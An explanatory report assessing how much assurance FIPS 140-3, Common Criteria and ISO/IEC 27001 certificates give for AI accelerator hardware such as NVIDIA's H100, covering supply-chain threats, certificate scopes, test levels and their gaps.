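# Whether FIPS 140-3, Common Criteria and ISO/IEC 27001 certifications give meaningful assurance for AI accelerator hardware

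## AI accelerators, the ways they can be compromised, and what a certificate is

An AI accelerator is a chip, together with its memory and circuit board, built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) such as NVIDIA's H100, but some, such as Google's TPU, were designed for AI from the start. Companies train large models on many thousands of these devices and then run the finished models on them. The devices therefore hold the numerical weights that make up a model and whatever users type into it. Someone who controls an accelerator could copy this valuable data or quietly change the result of a computation.

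Buyers and governments often take three certifications as signs that AI accelerators are secure. FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, check signatures and store keys. Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. None of them is specific to AI hardware. Assurance means justified confidence that a product meets its maker's security claims. Whether these certifications give it depends on what each one examines and which kinds of attack concern the buyer.

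### The parts of an accelerator

The H100 is no longer NVIDIA's newest data-centre GPU, but outside researchers have described its security parts in unusual detail. Its compute die, a single piece of silicon made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, measures 814 square millimetres and has 80 billion transistors (NVIDIA, 2022). In the most common server version, five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, totalling 80 gigabytes, sit beside the die in the same package. The package sits on a board that connects to the server's main processor through PCIe, the standard link, and to other GPUs through NVLink, NVIDIA's own, much faster link.

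Most of the die does arithmetic, but a few small processors on it handle security. NVIDIA has published little about them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out their roles by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the next processor's firmware (the stored software that starts and controls the hardware). The GPU System Processor then manages the device and agrees encryption keys with the driver on the main processor. A third, called SEC2, decrypts incoming data, wipes memory after use and appears to produce the signed reports that identify the GPU.

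These processors rely on a root of trust, the small part of a chip on which its other security checks depend. On the H100, it consists of boot code fixed in the silicon and a secret identity key written during manufacturing into fuses, tiny elements that can be written only once. Some boards add a separate controller made by Microchip, which also checks the first firmware before it runs. Much of the remaining firmware comes with NVIDIA's driver rather than being stored on the GPU, and the server loads it into the chip at start-up.

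Even after this work, Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor performs which function. An NVIDIA talk assigned attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, while the patents assign it to SEC2. They consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted area, but it could matter a good deal to someone reading a certificate that covers only one of them.

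### Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing

In secure boot, each piece of code verifies the digital signature on the next before handing over control. On the H100, the order runs from the Microchip controller, where there is one, to the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor and SEC2, and the device refuses anything that NVIDIA has not signed. A valid signature shows who approved the firmware, but not whether it contains mistakes or hidden functions.

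Attestation lets a remote customer check which device and firmware are in use. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware (cryptographic fingerprints of the code) to derive a signing key, which it uses to sign a report containing up to 64 such measurements. The customer's software follows a chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. A customer who accepts the result is trusting NVIDIA at every step.

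Confidential computing protects data while a machine is processing it, even from the company that operates the machine. The customer's program runs in an isolated virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and the GPU isolates a region of its memory for that program. Data is encrypted when it crosses the PCIe link, but in the GPU's memory it must be unencrypted for the chip to compute on it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, report that NVLink traffic is also unencrypted when several H100-generation GPUs work together; Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts it. They also say that the design does not address sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service.

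Those exclusions are probably tolerable for most cloud customers, but a developer worried about foreign intelligence services would be less willing to accept them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It calls for tamper protection for both the compute cores and the memory, and it lists as a gap that commercial designs exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover.

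### From design files to the data centre

NVIDIA designs chips but owns no factories to make them. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as foundries, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as memory suppliers, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package the products. Each handover gives another group a chance to tamper with the hardware.

A chip can first be compromised during design. Chip designers commonly buy ready-made circuit blocks, and they may hire outside firms to add the circuits that the factory later uses to test each chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) treats both groups as untrusted, since a block supplier has full control over its own block and a test-circuit contractor can see the whole design. A dishonest employee or a corrupted design tool could do the same harm.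 Dark Reading's *4 Current Integrated Circuit Security Threats and How to Protect Against Them* includes corrupted design tools in its survey of the chip life cycle.

The finished design then goes to the foundry as a layout file, a geometric description of every layer of the chip. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), a single foundry employee with access to the files could swap some of the standard logic cells for altered ones, and so could an outsider who intercepts the files or breaks into the foundry's submission portal. A foundry that was malicious as a whole could make a much wider range of changes. It could change the doping of individual transistors (the impurities that determine how they conduct) or, as *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) describes, add circuits in the empty spaces of the layout. Most chip design companies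 have no practical alternative to relying on a foundry. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, notes that they use offshore foundries, especially for the most advanced processes, and also considers what several dishonest suppliers could do together.

Packaging joins the compute die to its memory stacks through an interposer, a thin layer of wiring beneath them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that these components are separable and that someone could tamper with the connections between them. A packaging contractor, or the memory maker earlier in the supply chain, would have the opportunity. Testing and key-setting create a different risk. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, states that manufacturing destroys every other copy of the private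 key that goes into a GPU's fuses. A buyer has to take this on trust, and anyone who kept a copy could make another device pass for that GPU.

After packaging, contractors mount the part on a board. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of sensors, describes how a compromised assembler can replace components, add a small circuit or reroute the board's wiring. None of these methods is specific to sensors. The finished boards then pass through shippers and distributors, where an attacker can open a shipment and alter it. The *TAME Report* on microelectronics describes this practice, called interdiction, for routers and flash drives. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware vendors give customers the means to detect any meaningful change made during shipping, but the mechanisms they describe support a narrower claim. Attestation would expose a counterfeit GPU without a genuine key, or a GPU with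 altered firmware. It would not expose an extra component soldered to the board, because the key and the firmware measurements would be unchanged.

After an accelerator enters service, driver releases bring new firmware, and technicians repair and replace boards. At this stage, the data centre's staff, repair contractors and anyone who can sign updates at NVIDIA have the opportunity to compromise it. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), which concerns microcontrollers, argues that hardware changes are most plausible during design or manufacture, and firmware changes during programming and repair, when legitimate reprogramming can hide them. It adds that no single company can see the whole supply chain.

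NVIDIA likewise warns shareholders in its annual report that it cannot guarantee that its supply chain is uncompromised, and that it has limited ability to monitor its suppliers' security practices. Companies include such warnings on legal advice to cover every eventuality, so this one is not evidence that anyone has tampered with a GPU. But since NVIDIA offers no guarantee itself, a certificate would have to base that confidence on something else.

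### Five threats

The possible problems fall into five groups, which differ in who causes them and in who would like them found.

An accidental flaw is a mistake in the circuits, the firmware or the way they fit together. Gu and colleagues found one on the H100, where part of the command traffic between the driver and the GPU System Processor passed through shared memory unencrypted. The maker normally wants to know about such mistakes, so it shares the examiner's goal of finding them.

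A maker's backdoor is a deliberately hidden way to access the product or change what it does. The company being evaluated is then the one hiding the problem, and it writes the documents that the laboratory reads. It also holds the keys that sign genuine firmware, so a backdoored product would pass both secure boot and attestation.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. The concern here is a Trojan that a supplier or foundry adds without the maker's knowledge. It usually has a trigger that activates under some rare condition and a payload that then leaks a secret or disturbs a computation. Because the payload is inactive until then, ordinary testing can miss the Trojan, as laboratory experiments have shown.

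Tampering or substitution after manufacture covers altered boards, swapped components and counterfeits. The problem lies in the particular device that reached the customer, even if the design is sound and every other unit is genuine.

The last threat is malicious firmware signed with stolen or abused keys. Secure boot accepts this firmware because its signature is valid, but attestation may still detect it. NVIDIA signs its reference values through a separate chain of certificates, so malicious firmware signed by a thief who held only the firmware key would produce a measurement that matches nothing on the published list, provided the code that takes the measurement is intact. If an insider could approve both the firmware and the reference values, the malicious firmware would pass that check.

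Deliberate threats matter more to some buyers than to others. A hospital renting a few GPUs has more to fear from an ordinary bug. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by contrast, considers data centres that rival governments would both have to trust. It says that hardware backdoors are not necessarily a concern in most security situations, but that this one calls for confidence that none of the many firms in the supply chain, including NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel, has introduced a vulnerability. It adds that nobody yet knows what would provide that confidence.

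### How certification works

Certification schemes share a basic structure. A standard sets out requirements. The vendor chooses what to submit, which fixes the scope, and pays an independent laboratory to examine it. An accreditation body has already checked that the laboratory is competent. The laboratory sends its findings to an authority, which reviews them and issues the certificate. For FIPS 140-3, the authority is the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the US and Canadian governments run together. For Common Criteria, it is a national certification body. ISO/IEC 27001 differs in that the auditing company itself issues the certificate, under the supervision of an accreditation body.

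Public records show part of how long the review takes. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from a project that tracks certification data, follows an NVIDIA module named Vera PSC through the CMVP's queue in 2026. The module spent 4 days at the fee stage and 22 days waiting for a reviewer, and by early November it had been under review for 51 days. These figures exclude the laboratory's work, which is finished before the authority's begins.

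The resulting certificate is precise and rather modest in scope. A certificate sheet from NIST (2025) lists a number, date and vendor for each module, and exact versions for some. The entry for a Privoro security module, for example, specifies one hardware version and firmware 1.0.1. Strictly, a later firmware release is a different item from the certified one. According to the same sheet, the certification mark "does not imply product endorsement" by NIST or the U.S. or Canadian government.

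A certificate can cover a component, a whole product or an organisation, and buyers easily confuse them. Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 Certifications*, a vendor's guide, describes a server whose validated module is a cryptographic card inside the case. The server's maker can truthfully advertise validated cryptography although nobody has examined the rest of the machine. Chip companies often submit individual parts. NIST's *IUT List*, a register of modules under test, has separate entries for a Google random number generator, an inline encryption engine and a compression and cryptography engine, all dated February 2026. Vendors can also submit something larger. The H100 GPU holds a FIPS 140-3 certificate, which Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announced as Level 2, but the certificate covers only what is inside the module's cryptographic boundary.

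An organisational certificate is less directly related to the chip. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor looks at how a company assesses risks, controls access and responds to incidents, and need not examine any product. Companies can also describe certification loosely. NVIDIA's annual report, for example, says its suppliers are certified by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in fabrication, assembly, quality control, reliability and testing. ISO writes standards, but other bodies issue the certificates, and the listed areas concern quality more than security.

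### When a certificate gives meaningful assurance

A certificate gives meaningful assurance against a given threat if the examination would probably have found the problem had there been one. The reasoning is the same as for a medical test. Suppose a share *p* of products has some problem, the examination catches it with probability *d*, and sound products always pass. The share of certified products that still have the problem is then

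*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If one product in ten has the problem and the examination catches four cases in five, about 2 per cent of certified products still have it, and the buyer has learned a great deal from the certificate. If the examination catches only one case in twenty, 9.5 per cent of certified products still have it, and the buyer knows hardly more than before. These numbers are illustrative, and for most of the threats nobody has measured the detection rate *d* directly. It has to be estimated from what examiners look at, how hard they look, and what later turned up in products that had passed.

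The same certificate can give very different assurance against different threats. An evaluator who reads source code and attacks the device for several weeks may have a fair chance of finding an accidental flaw in the firmware, but almost no chance of finding a few altered transistors among 80 billion. If someone modifies a board in a warehouse after the laboratory has finished, *d* is zero unless the examined design would itself reveal the change to the customer. Certification can also help indirectly by giving vendors a reason to find and correct their own mistakes before the examination, but this does little against someone who has hidden a change on purpose.

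## What FIPS 140-3 tests

FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), is only a few pages long and contains few technical requirements of its own. It adopts two international standards. ISO/IEC 19790 sets the requirements for a cryptographic module, and ISO/IEC 24759 specifies the evidence that the vendor must supply and the checks that the laboratory must carry out for each requirement. ISO/IEC 19790 also has annexes that a national authority may change, and NIST has modified or replaced all of them. NIST therefore decides which algorithms, key-exchange methods and login methods count as approved.

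Laboratories also follow NIST's implementation guidance, which interprets the requirements for particular technologies. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists four revisions in 2026, the latest on 20 November. FIPS 140-3 is based on two ISO standards, in editions from 2012 and 2017. *Exciting News*, a notice from the testing laboratory atsec, reports new editions of both in 2025, but NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* still referred to the old ones in January 2026. Readers have to buy the ISO texts or ask NIST for one of a limited number of free copies, so many of the buyers who ask for FIPS 140-3 certificates have probably never read the requirements.

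NIST says the requirements in FIPS 140-3 help protect sensitive but unclassified information against adversaries such as hackers, political activists and economic competitors. It does not include foreign intelligence services among its examples. NIST also warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and leaves the operator to judge whether the protection is good enough.

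### The eleven requirement areas

Three of the eleven areas concern the module's design and interfaces. The vendor must define the cryptographic boundary, list every hardware, software and firmware component inside it, and describe every interface and data path. It must also list the module's services, such as encrypting data or checking a signature, and state who may use them. atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020) notes two useful requirements that the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, lacked. A service must now indicate when it uses an approved algorithm, and the module must report a name and version that an operator can match to the public validation record.

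Two more areas cover firmware integrity and the module's software environment. At start-up, the module compares its firmware with a stored reference value. At Level 1 this can be a plain hash, which anyone can compute. It detects accidental corruption, but not tampering by an attacker who can rewrite both the firmware and the stored hash. Higher levels require methods that depend on a key. If the module accepts new firmware after it leaves the factory, it must test the new code when loading it and change its reported version.

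Several areas also cover physical protection. One covers attempts to open, probe or overheat the device. Another, non-invasive security, covers side channels, which are unintended signals such as power use or timing that can reveal a key. In a third, mitigation of other attacks, the vendor can describe defences that have no testable requirements yet.

The area on keys requires the module to generate keys by approved methods, control how they enter and leave, and be able to erase any that it holds unprotected. The area on self-tests requires it to run each algorithm on a built-in problem with a known answer before first using it. If the result is wrong, the module enters an error state and stops releasing data. From Level 3, it must also repeat its self-tests periodically and automatically.

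The last area, life-cycle assurance, covers how the vendor develops, tests, delivers and retires the module. It is the only part of FIPS 140-3 that addresses the supply chain.

### Levels 1 to 4

A module receives a level in each area that applies to it, and its overall level is the lowest of these. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012) states that the cryptographic techniques are identical at all four levels. A Level 4 module protects its keys better than a Level 1 module against someone who has physical possession of the device, but its encryption is no stronger. The levels are meant for settings that range from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location.

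atsec (2019) sets out the differences area by area, and AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), part of a guide for hardware designers, explains the physical ones.

| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | Evidence of tampering; opaque covering | Strong enclosure; response to opened covers or doors; resistance to probing | Detection and response over the whole enclosure |
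| Abnormal voltage and temperature | No requirement | No requirement | Protective circuits, or laboratory testing under abnormal conditions | Protective circuits, plus defences against deliberately induced faults |
| Firmware integrity check | Hash, keyed code or digital signature | Keyed code or digital signature | Digital signature | Digital signature |
| Operator login | None required | By role or identity | By identity | By identity, with several factors |
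| Side-channel defences, if the vendor claims any | Documented | Documented | Tested | Tested |
| Delivery | Initialisation procedures | Procedures for detecting tampering in transit | As Level 2 | As Level 2, plus login with information from the vendor |

Level 1 requires very little of the hardware. The coating it requires is passivation, the sealing layer that ordinary commercial chips already have, which will not stop or record an attack. Level 2, the level of the H100's certificate, requires that tampering leave visible signs. These signs help only if someone inspects the device and knows what it should look like.

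At Level 3, the module has to erase every unprotected secret immediately when someone opens a removable cover. This level also covers voltage and temperature, because a chip outside its normal range makes mistakes, and an attacker can use a well-timed mistake to skip a security check or expose a key. The vendor can either build in circuits that detect abnormal conditions and then shut the module down or erase its secrets, or have the laboratory show by testing that such conditions do not compromise the module. Level 4 requires the circuits and adds protection against deliberate faults, which ISO/IEC defines to include those caused by brief voltage changes, radiation, lasers and disturbed clock signals.

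Measured by the number of test requirements, the levels differ most in physical security. By atsec's count in 2020, there were 366 requirements at Level 1 and 480 at Level 3. Physical security accounted for 14 at Level 1 and 68 at Level 3, while side channels accounted for three and four. A buyer who sees only "FIPS validated" therefore knows that the vendor met several hundred requirements, but the device may have no more physical protection than any other chip.

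### How the testing works

FIPS 140-3 validation begins with the algorithms, which NIST tests under a separate scheme, the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program. NIST supplies test vectors, which are inputs with known correct outputs, and checks the results that the vendor's implementation produces. This has a good chance of catching errors such as an encryption circuit that mishandles one key length or a signature check that accepts a bad signature. The tests cover the implementation's mathematics and very little else, so an implementation can pass them while leaking its key through its power consumption.

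Modules that generate keys also need a source of randomness. Test vectors cannot show that the source is good, because a generator that starts from a predictable value can still produce output that looks random. The laboratory therefore assesses the source's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Vendors commonly use physical noise, such as tiny timing variations in ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates that continuously switch on and off. The laboratory examines statistics on samples from the source and the vendor's explanation of why it is unpredictable. NIST's guidance of April 2026 strongly recommends evaluating physical noise sources under several operating conditions, and makes this compulsory after 31 December 2026. Until then, a source could pass on evidence from one set of conditions, even though heat and voltage can change how the noise behaves.

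The laboratory then examines the module itself, and much of this work is reading the vendor's documentation. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), NIST's supplement to the ISO test standard, requires the tester to check a block diagram of the hardware in which the vendor has labelled each connection with the type of information it carries. The tester also confirms that the vendor has listed, for each processor in the module, the code it runs, the memory that holds the code, and the other hardware it communicates with.

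Other checks involve operating the device. To test erasure, the tester identifies the secrets present, gives the erase command, and tries to perform cryptographic operations with each secret. For hard enclosures at Levels 3 and 4, the tester checks hardness at the lowest and highest temperatures the module is expected to encounter in use, storage and distribution. The tester has to describe the method and the result in the report, not just answer yes or no. Where a vendor's reasoning is unclear, Schaffer puts the burden of proof on the vendor.

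The tester works carefully but mainly confirms that the module has the properties on a list. FIPS 140-3 testing does not include weeks in which an expert attacks the module in whatever way seems promising. The closest it comes to examining known weaknesses is requiring vendors to list any entries for the module in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and to either show that each is irrelevant to security or explain how they have addressed it. The tester checks that account.

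In the last step, which can take months, the CMVP reviews the laboratory's submission and resolves its comments with the laboratory. The reviewers can catch a missing test or a poor argument, but they do not repeat the tests, so they depend on the laboratory and the vendor for the facts.

### What the laboratory sees of the design

Under FIPS 140-3, the testing laboratory sees more of the design than many buyers might expect. Even at Level 1, the vendor must provide annotated source code, schematics or hardware description language (HDL), the code from which design tools generate a circuit. The comments help the tester match the implementation to the documented design. From Level 2, the vendor must write firmware and HDL in high-level languages or justify any exception. At Level 4, the documentation must also state what should be true before and after each component runs.

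An honest programmer's mistake may well be visible in that material. However, the tester can read it only for components inside the boundary, and HDL describes a circuit long before it becomes silicon. Design tools turn the HDL into logic gates, engineers arrange the gates into a layout, and the foundry builds the layout. FIPS 140-3 does not require the laboratory to compare a finished chip with its HDL, so reading the HDL would not reveal a change made at any of these later stages.

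The development rules mostly require the vendor to work in an orderly way. The vendor must track every version of each component and document throughout the life cycle, and this tracking must be automated from Level 3. For software, firmware and hybrid modules, it must record the compiler and its settings, use production-grade tools, and run automated security diagnostics. It must also document its functional tests and, from Level 3, its tests of low-level parts. The tester reviews this documentation, so part of the assurance comes from the vendor's own testing.

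The standard has lighter requirements for delivery. At Level 1, the vendor must have procedures for installing and starting the module securely. From Level 2 up, it must also document how to detect tampering during delivery, such as someone opening a shipment. The standard requires only that these procedures be written, so the laboratory does not inspect the warehouse, and the customer still has to carry out the procedures on each device. The life-cycle requirements also do not include an audit of the foundry or the packaging contractor.

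### A boundary inside a chip

ISO/IEC 19790 defines the cryptographic boundary as an explicit perimeter around all of a module's components. That perimeter can enclose only part of a chip. NIST's guidance calls such modules "sub-chip cryptographic subsystems", and since February 2026 it has allowed one certificate to cover several of them if they meet certain conditions. A modern processor contains billions of transistors that have nothing to do with cryptography, and the vendor changes them more often than it changes the encryption circuits. Validating only the subsystem makes the work feasible, but it leaves the rest of the chip unexamined.

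AMD's "Genoa" module is a clear example. Genoa is the code name of a generation of EPYC server processors, which can serve as the main processors alongside GPUs in an AI server. It contains a small security processor, the AMD Secure Processor (ASP). NIST's *Certificate #4941* (2025) lists the module as AMD ASP Cryptographic CoProcessor ("Genoa"), a name a buyer could easily take to cover the whole security processor.

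AMD (2025) describes a much smaller module in its security policy, the public document that accompanies every certificate. The boundary contains only firmware called fips_firmware, a circuit that performs RSA signature calculations, and a circuit that computes SHA2-384 hashes. This mix of firmware and hardware makes it a firmware-hybrid module. The processor that runs the non-cryptographic code in fips_firmware is on the same chip but outside the boundary.

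The module has one job, which takes place while the server is starting:

1. The bootloader, the code that starts the security processor, loads fips_firmware into memory.
2. The module tests its hash and RSA circuits on problems with known answers, then checks its own firmware against a hash that AMD computed when it built the code.
3. The bootloader gives the module a database of keys, a signature on that database, and the RSA public key with which to check the signature.
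4. The module reports success or failure. After a success, it removes itself from memory and does nothing more until the next reset.

The third step explains the certificate's caveat that NIST gives "no assurance of minimum security" for keys that come from outside the module. This might be a minor qualification for a module that generates most of its own keys, but here it applies to the only key the module uses. If the bootloader supplied an attacker's public key and a database that the attacker had signed, the module would correctly report a valid signature. Whether the server starts with genuine keys depends on the bootloader, which is outside the boundary. AMD states that nobody can change the bootloader code that interacts with the module. That may be true, but the certificate covers the signature calculation, not the choice of key.

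The other entries are equally modest. The module is at Level 1 overall, and its physical protection consists of production-grade parts and a standard sealing coat over the whole processor chip. It generates no keys or random numbers, so there was no entropy source to assess. Non-invasive security and mitigation of other attacks are marked not applicable. The certificate covers seven EPYC models and one exact version, and the module works only if the server manufacturer switched it on during production. An administrator can check this with a command that shows "FipsStatus: PASS".

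AMD's security policy also shows how closely vendor and laboratory work together. The laboratory, atsec, prepared the document from material AMD supplied, and the two exchanged drafts during testing. AMD says atsec did not alter the technical statements. Such cooperation is normal and helps make the documents accurate, but it means the public account of the module is essentially the vendor's own.

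NIST and AMD disclose the certificate's limits, so it does not mislead anyone who reads it, and checking signatures at start-up is worth doing correctly. But the certificate provides almost no evidence about the features an AI cloud customer would care about most, such as encrypting a virtual machine's memory or signing attestation reports, because none of them is a service of this module.

AMD's hardware does not require a small boundary. NIST's *Certificate #5237* (2026) covers the corresponding coprocessor in two of AMD's Ryzen AI chips as a hardware module with many algorithms, including AES encryption, key derivation and a random-number generator. This module is also at Level 1 and has the same caveat about external keys, and non-invasive security is again marked not applicable.

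### Why side channels usually go untested

According to NIST, the major change from FIPS 140-2 was the introduction of side-channel requirements. Both AMD certificates omit them, which is allowed because the requirements apply only to defences the vendor says it has implemented. If the vendor claims none, the area is not applicable and does not lower the overall level. At Levels 1 and 2, a vendor that claims a defence only has to document it and its effectiveness.

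A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17825, specifies the measurements. ISO/IEC (2024) applies them only to Levels 3 and 4, with testing at the module's boundary and through the inputs and outputs available there. In January 2026, NIST's standards page still listed an August 2021 revision of its own supplement on the subject as a draft.

Vendors therefore have little reason to claim protection against side-channel attacks. A claim brings extra work and, at the higher levels, a risk of failing, while a competitor who claims nothing can receive the same overall level. "Not applicable" on a certificate means that this part of the examination did not take place, so the product may still be vulnerable to these attacks. This omission matters for an accelerator in a shared data centre, where other customers and the operator may be able to observe timing or power use.

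### Approved algorithms and their strength

FIPS 140-3 validation looks for flaws in how a module implements cryptographic algorithms, not for weaknesses in the algorithms themselves, though either can leave data unprotected. ISO/IEC 19790 states that an approval authority judges algorithms on their cryptographic or mathematical merits, separately from module testing. For example, a laboratory testing an RSA implementation checks that it computes RSA correctly, but not whether someone has found a faster way to break RSA.

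For most buyers this is a reasonable division of labour. Cryptographers around the world study the approved algorithms for years, and a laboratory could add little in a few weeks. NIST also revises its list, and it ended most uses of the Triple-DES cipher in January 2024. But any mistake in the list carries over to every module. NIST once approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that many cryptographers came to regard as a backdoor, and a correct implementation of it passed validation.

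*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so buyers cannot yet tell whether the weaknesses affect any particular FIPS 140-3 certificate.

### FIPS 140-3 against the five threats

FIPS 140-3 gives real assurance against accidental flaws, but only within a narrow area. Test vectors are good at finding wrong calculations, the erasure test can expose keys that should have been erased, and a labelled block diagram may reveal a secret travelling along an unprotected path. Testing is much less likely to detect other kinds of mistakes, such as a memory error that appears only after an unusual sequence of commands, and it has almost no chance of detecting a flaw outside the cryptographic boundary.

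A backdoor planted by the vendor is much harder to find. The tester has a real chance of noticing one in the annotated source code and HDL, and a vendor that left a secret interface out of its documents would violate the standard. But the vendor chooses the boundary, and could put the backdoor in a part of the chip that the laboratory never sees. Even inside the boundary, a tester matching code to a design document may not be looking for an innocent-looking line that does something else.

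A hardware Trojan added by a foundry would not appear in the HDL, so detection would depend on the functional tests. Suppose the Trojan corrupts an encryption circuit only when one particular 64-bit value appears in the input. A million random test inputs would have about one chance in 18 trillion of including that value. The module's self-tests do no better, because they use the same few inputs every time, and a foundry that knew those inputs could easily design the Trojan to ignore them. The standard's defences against opening and probing a chip do not help either, because the Trojan is already in the silicon when the protective coating is applied.

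Protection against tampering and substitution after manufacture depends heavily on the certificate's level. Level 1 offers practically none. At Level 2, tamper evidence and delivery procedures give an attentive customer a fair chance of noticing that someone has opened the module. At Levels 3 and 4, the module should erase its secrets when someone opens it. These protections cover only what is inside the module's boundary. If the module is a block within a chip, an attacker could add a component to the circuit board or rewire the connections around the block without disturbing anything that FIPS 140-3 covers.

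Malicious firmware with a valid signature passes the integrity test even at Level 4, just as it passes secure boot. The customer can compare the module's reported version with the certificate, but malicious firmware could report the validated version. The best protection is to prevent theft or misuse of the signing key, but the vendor normally keeps that key on its own systems, outside the module that the laboratory examines.

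## What Common Criteria evaluates

Common Criteria lets each vendor choose requirements from a catalogue, whereas FIPS 140-3 gives every vendor the same list. Two products with Common Criteria certificates may therefore have met very different requirements, and a buyer has to read the documents behind a certificate to find out what the laboratory checked.

The vendor writes the main document, called the security target. It defines the target of evaluation, which is the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. A GPU maker could choose the whole circuit board, the chip alone, or a single security processor and its firmware. Everything else belongs to the operational environment, which the laboratory takes as given. The security target also lists the threats that the product should resist and the assumptions this resistance depends on, such as the device being kept in a locked room.

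The security target contains functional and assurance requirements. Functional requirements specify what the product must do, such as refusing unsigned firmware or erasing a key after use. Assurance requirements specify what evidence the developer must supply and how the evaluator must check it. For example, resistance to physical probing is a functional requirement, while the assurance requirements determine whether the evaluator reads a description of the chip's protective shield or spends weeks trying to get a probe through it. A vendor can therefore combine an ambitious functional claim with a light examination and still receive an accurate certificate.

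The evaluator checks that the security target is consistent and, at all but the lowest assurance level, that the functional requirements counter the listed threats. Nobody has to show that the list suits a particular buyer. Governments and industry groups limit the vendor's freedom by publishing protection profiles, which are standard sets of requirements for one class of product. A vendor that claims conformance to a profile adopts its threats and assumptions.

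### What an evaluation assurance level measures

Common Criteria groups its assurance requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). According to Common Criteria (2022), an EAL1 evaluator tests whether the product behaves as documented, and can do so without the developer's help. From EAL2, the developer supplies design information and its own test results. EAL4 adds source code or circuit descriptions. EAL5 requires semi-formal design descriptions, written in a notation with fixed rules, and EAL6 adds a mathematical model of the product's security policies.

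The evaluation assurance level (EAL) reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the vendor's claims, not whether those were the right claims to make. Suppose one GPU maker claims only that administrators must log in, and is evaluated at EAL5. Another claims that its GPU keeps different customers' data apart, and is evaluated at EAL2. The first product has the higher level, but the second certificate would be more useful to a cloud customer.

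Vendors can also add individual requirements to a level, which they usually show with a plus sign. A product at EAL4 with the strictest vulnerability analysis added has faced a harder attack test than a plain EAL5 product. The level number alone can therefore understate or overstate how rigorously a product was examined.

Cost limits which evaluation levels a maker of AI accelerators could realistically attempt. According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line, and developers are expected to plan for EAL5 from the start. The standard describes EAL7 as practical only for products with a narrow security function. That could include a small security processor but not a whole GPU.

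### The requirements that reach inside a chip

Five groups of assurance requirements affect whether an evaluator could find a problem in an accelerator or in how it was made. The table uses the codes that appear in certificates and security targets.

| Requirement | First appears | What changes at higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Design description (ADV_TDS) | EAL2 | Main parts at EAL2 and EAL3; individual modules from EAL4; semi-formal notation from EAL5 |
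| Source code or circuit description (ADV_IMP) | EAL4 | Developer links a sample to the design at EAL4 and EAL5, and all of it at EAL6 and EAL7 |
| Development-site security (ALC_DVS) | EAL3 | Developer identifies its measures up to EAL5, and must justify them as sufficient from EAL6 |
| Delivery (ALC_DEL) | EAL2 | No change up to EAL7 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | EAL1 | Search of public sources at EAL1; then attackers of basic (EAL2 and EAL3), enhanced-basic (EAL4), moderate (EAL5) and high potential (EAL6 and EAL7) |

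The design description divides the product into subsystems and, from EAL4, into modules. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the part of the standard that defines these requirements, calls for enough detail about a module that a developer could build it without making further design decisions. The description can classify each part as enforcing a security requirement, supporting one, or not interfering with any. A vendor hiding a backdoor would presumably put it in a part classified as non-interfering, where the evaluator has the least reason to look.

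A Common Criteria developer can withhold source code and circuit descriptions up to EAL3, whereas a laboratory testing a FIPS 140-3 module sees them even at Level 1. From EAL4, the material may show the hardware in more detail, because ISO/IEC accepts a chip's layout data as well as its hardware description language (HDL). An evaluator with the layout could in principle notice a change that a corrupted design tool made after engineers had finished the HDL. The developer may require the evaluator to read the material at the developer's premises.

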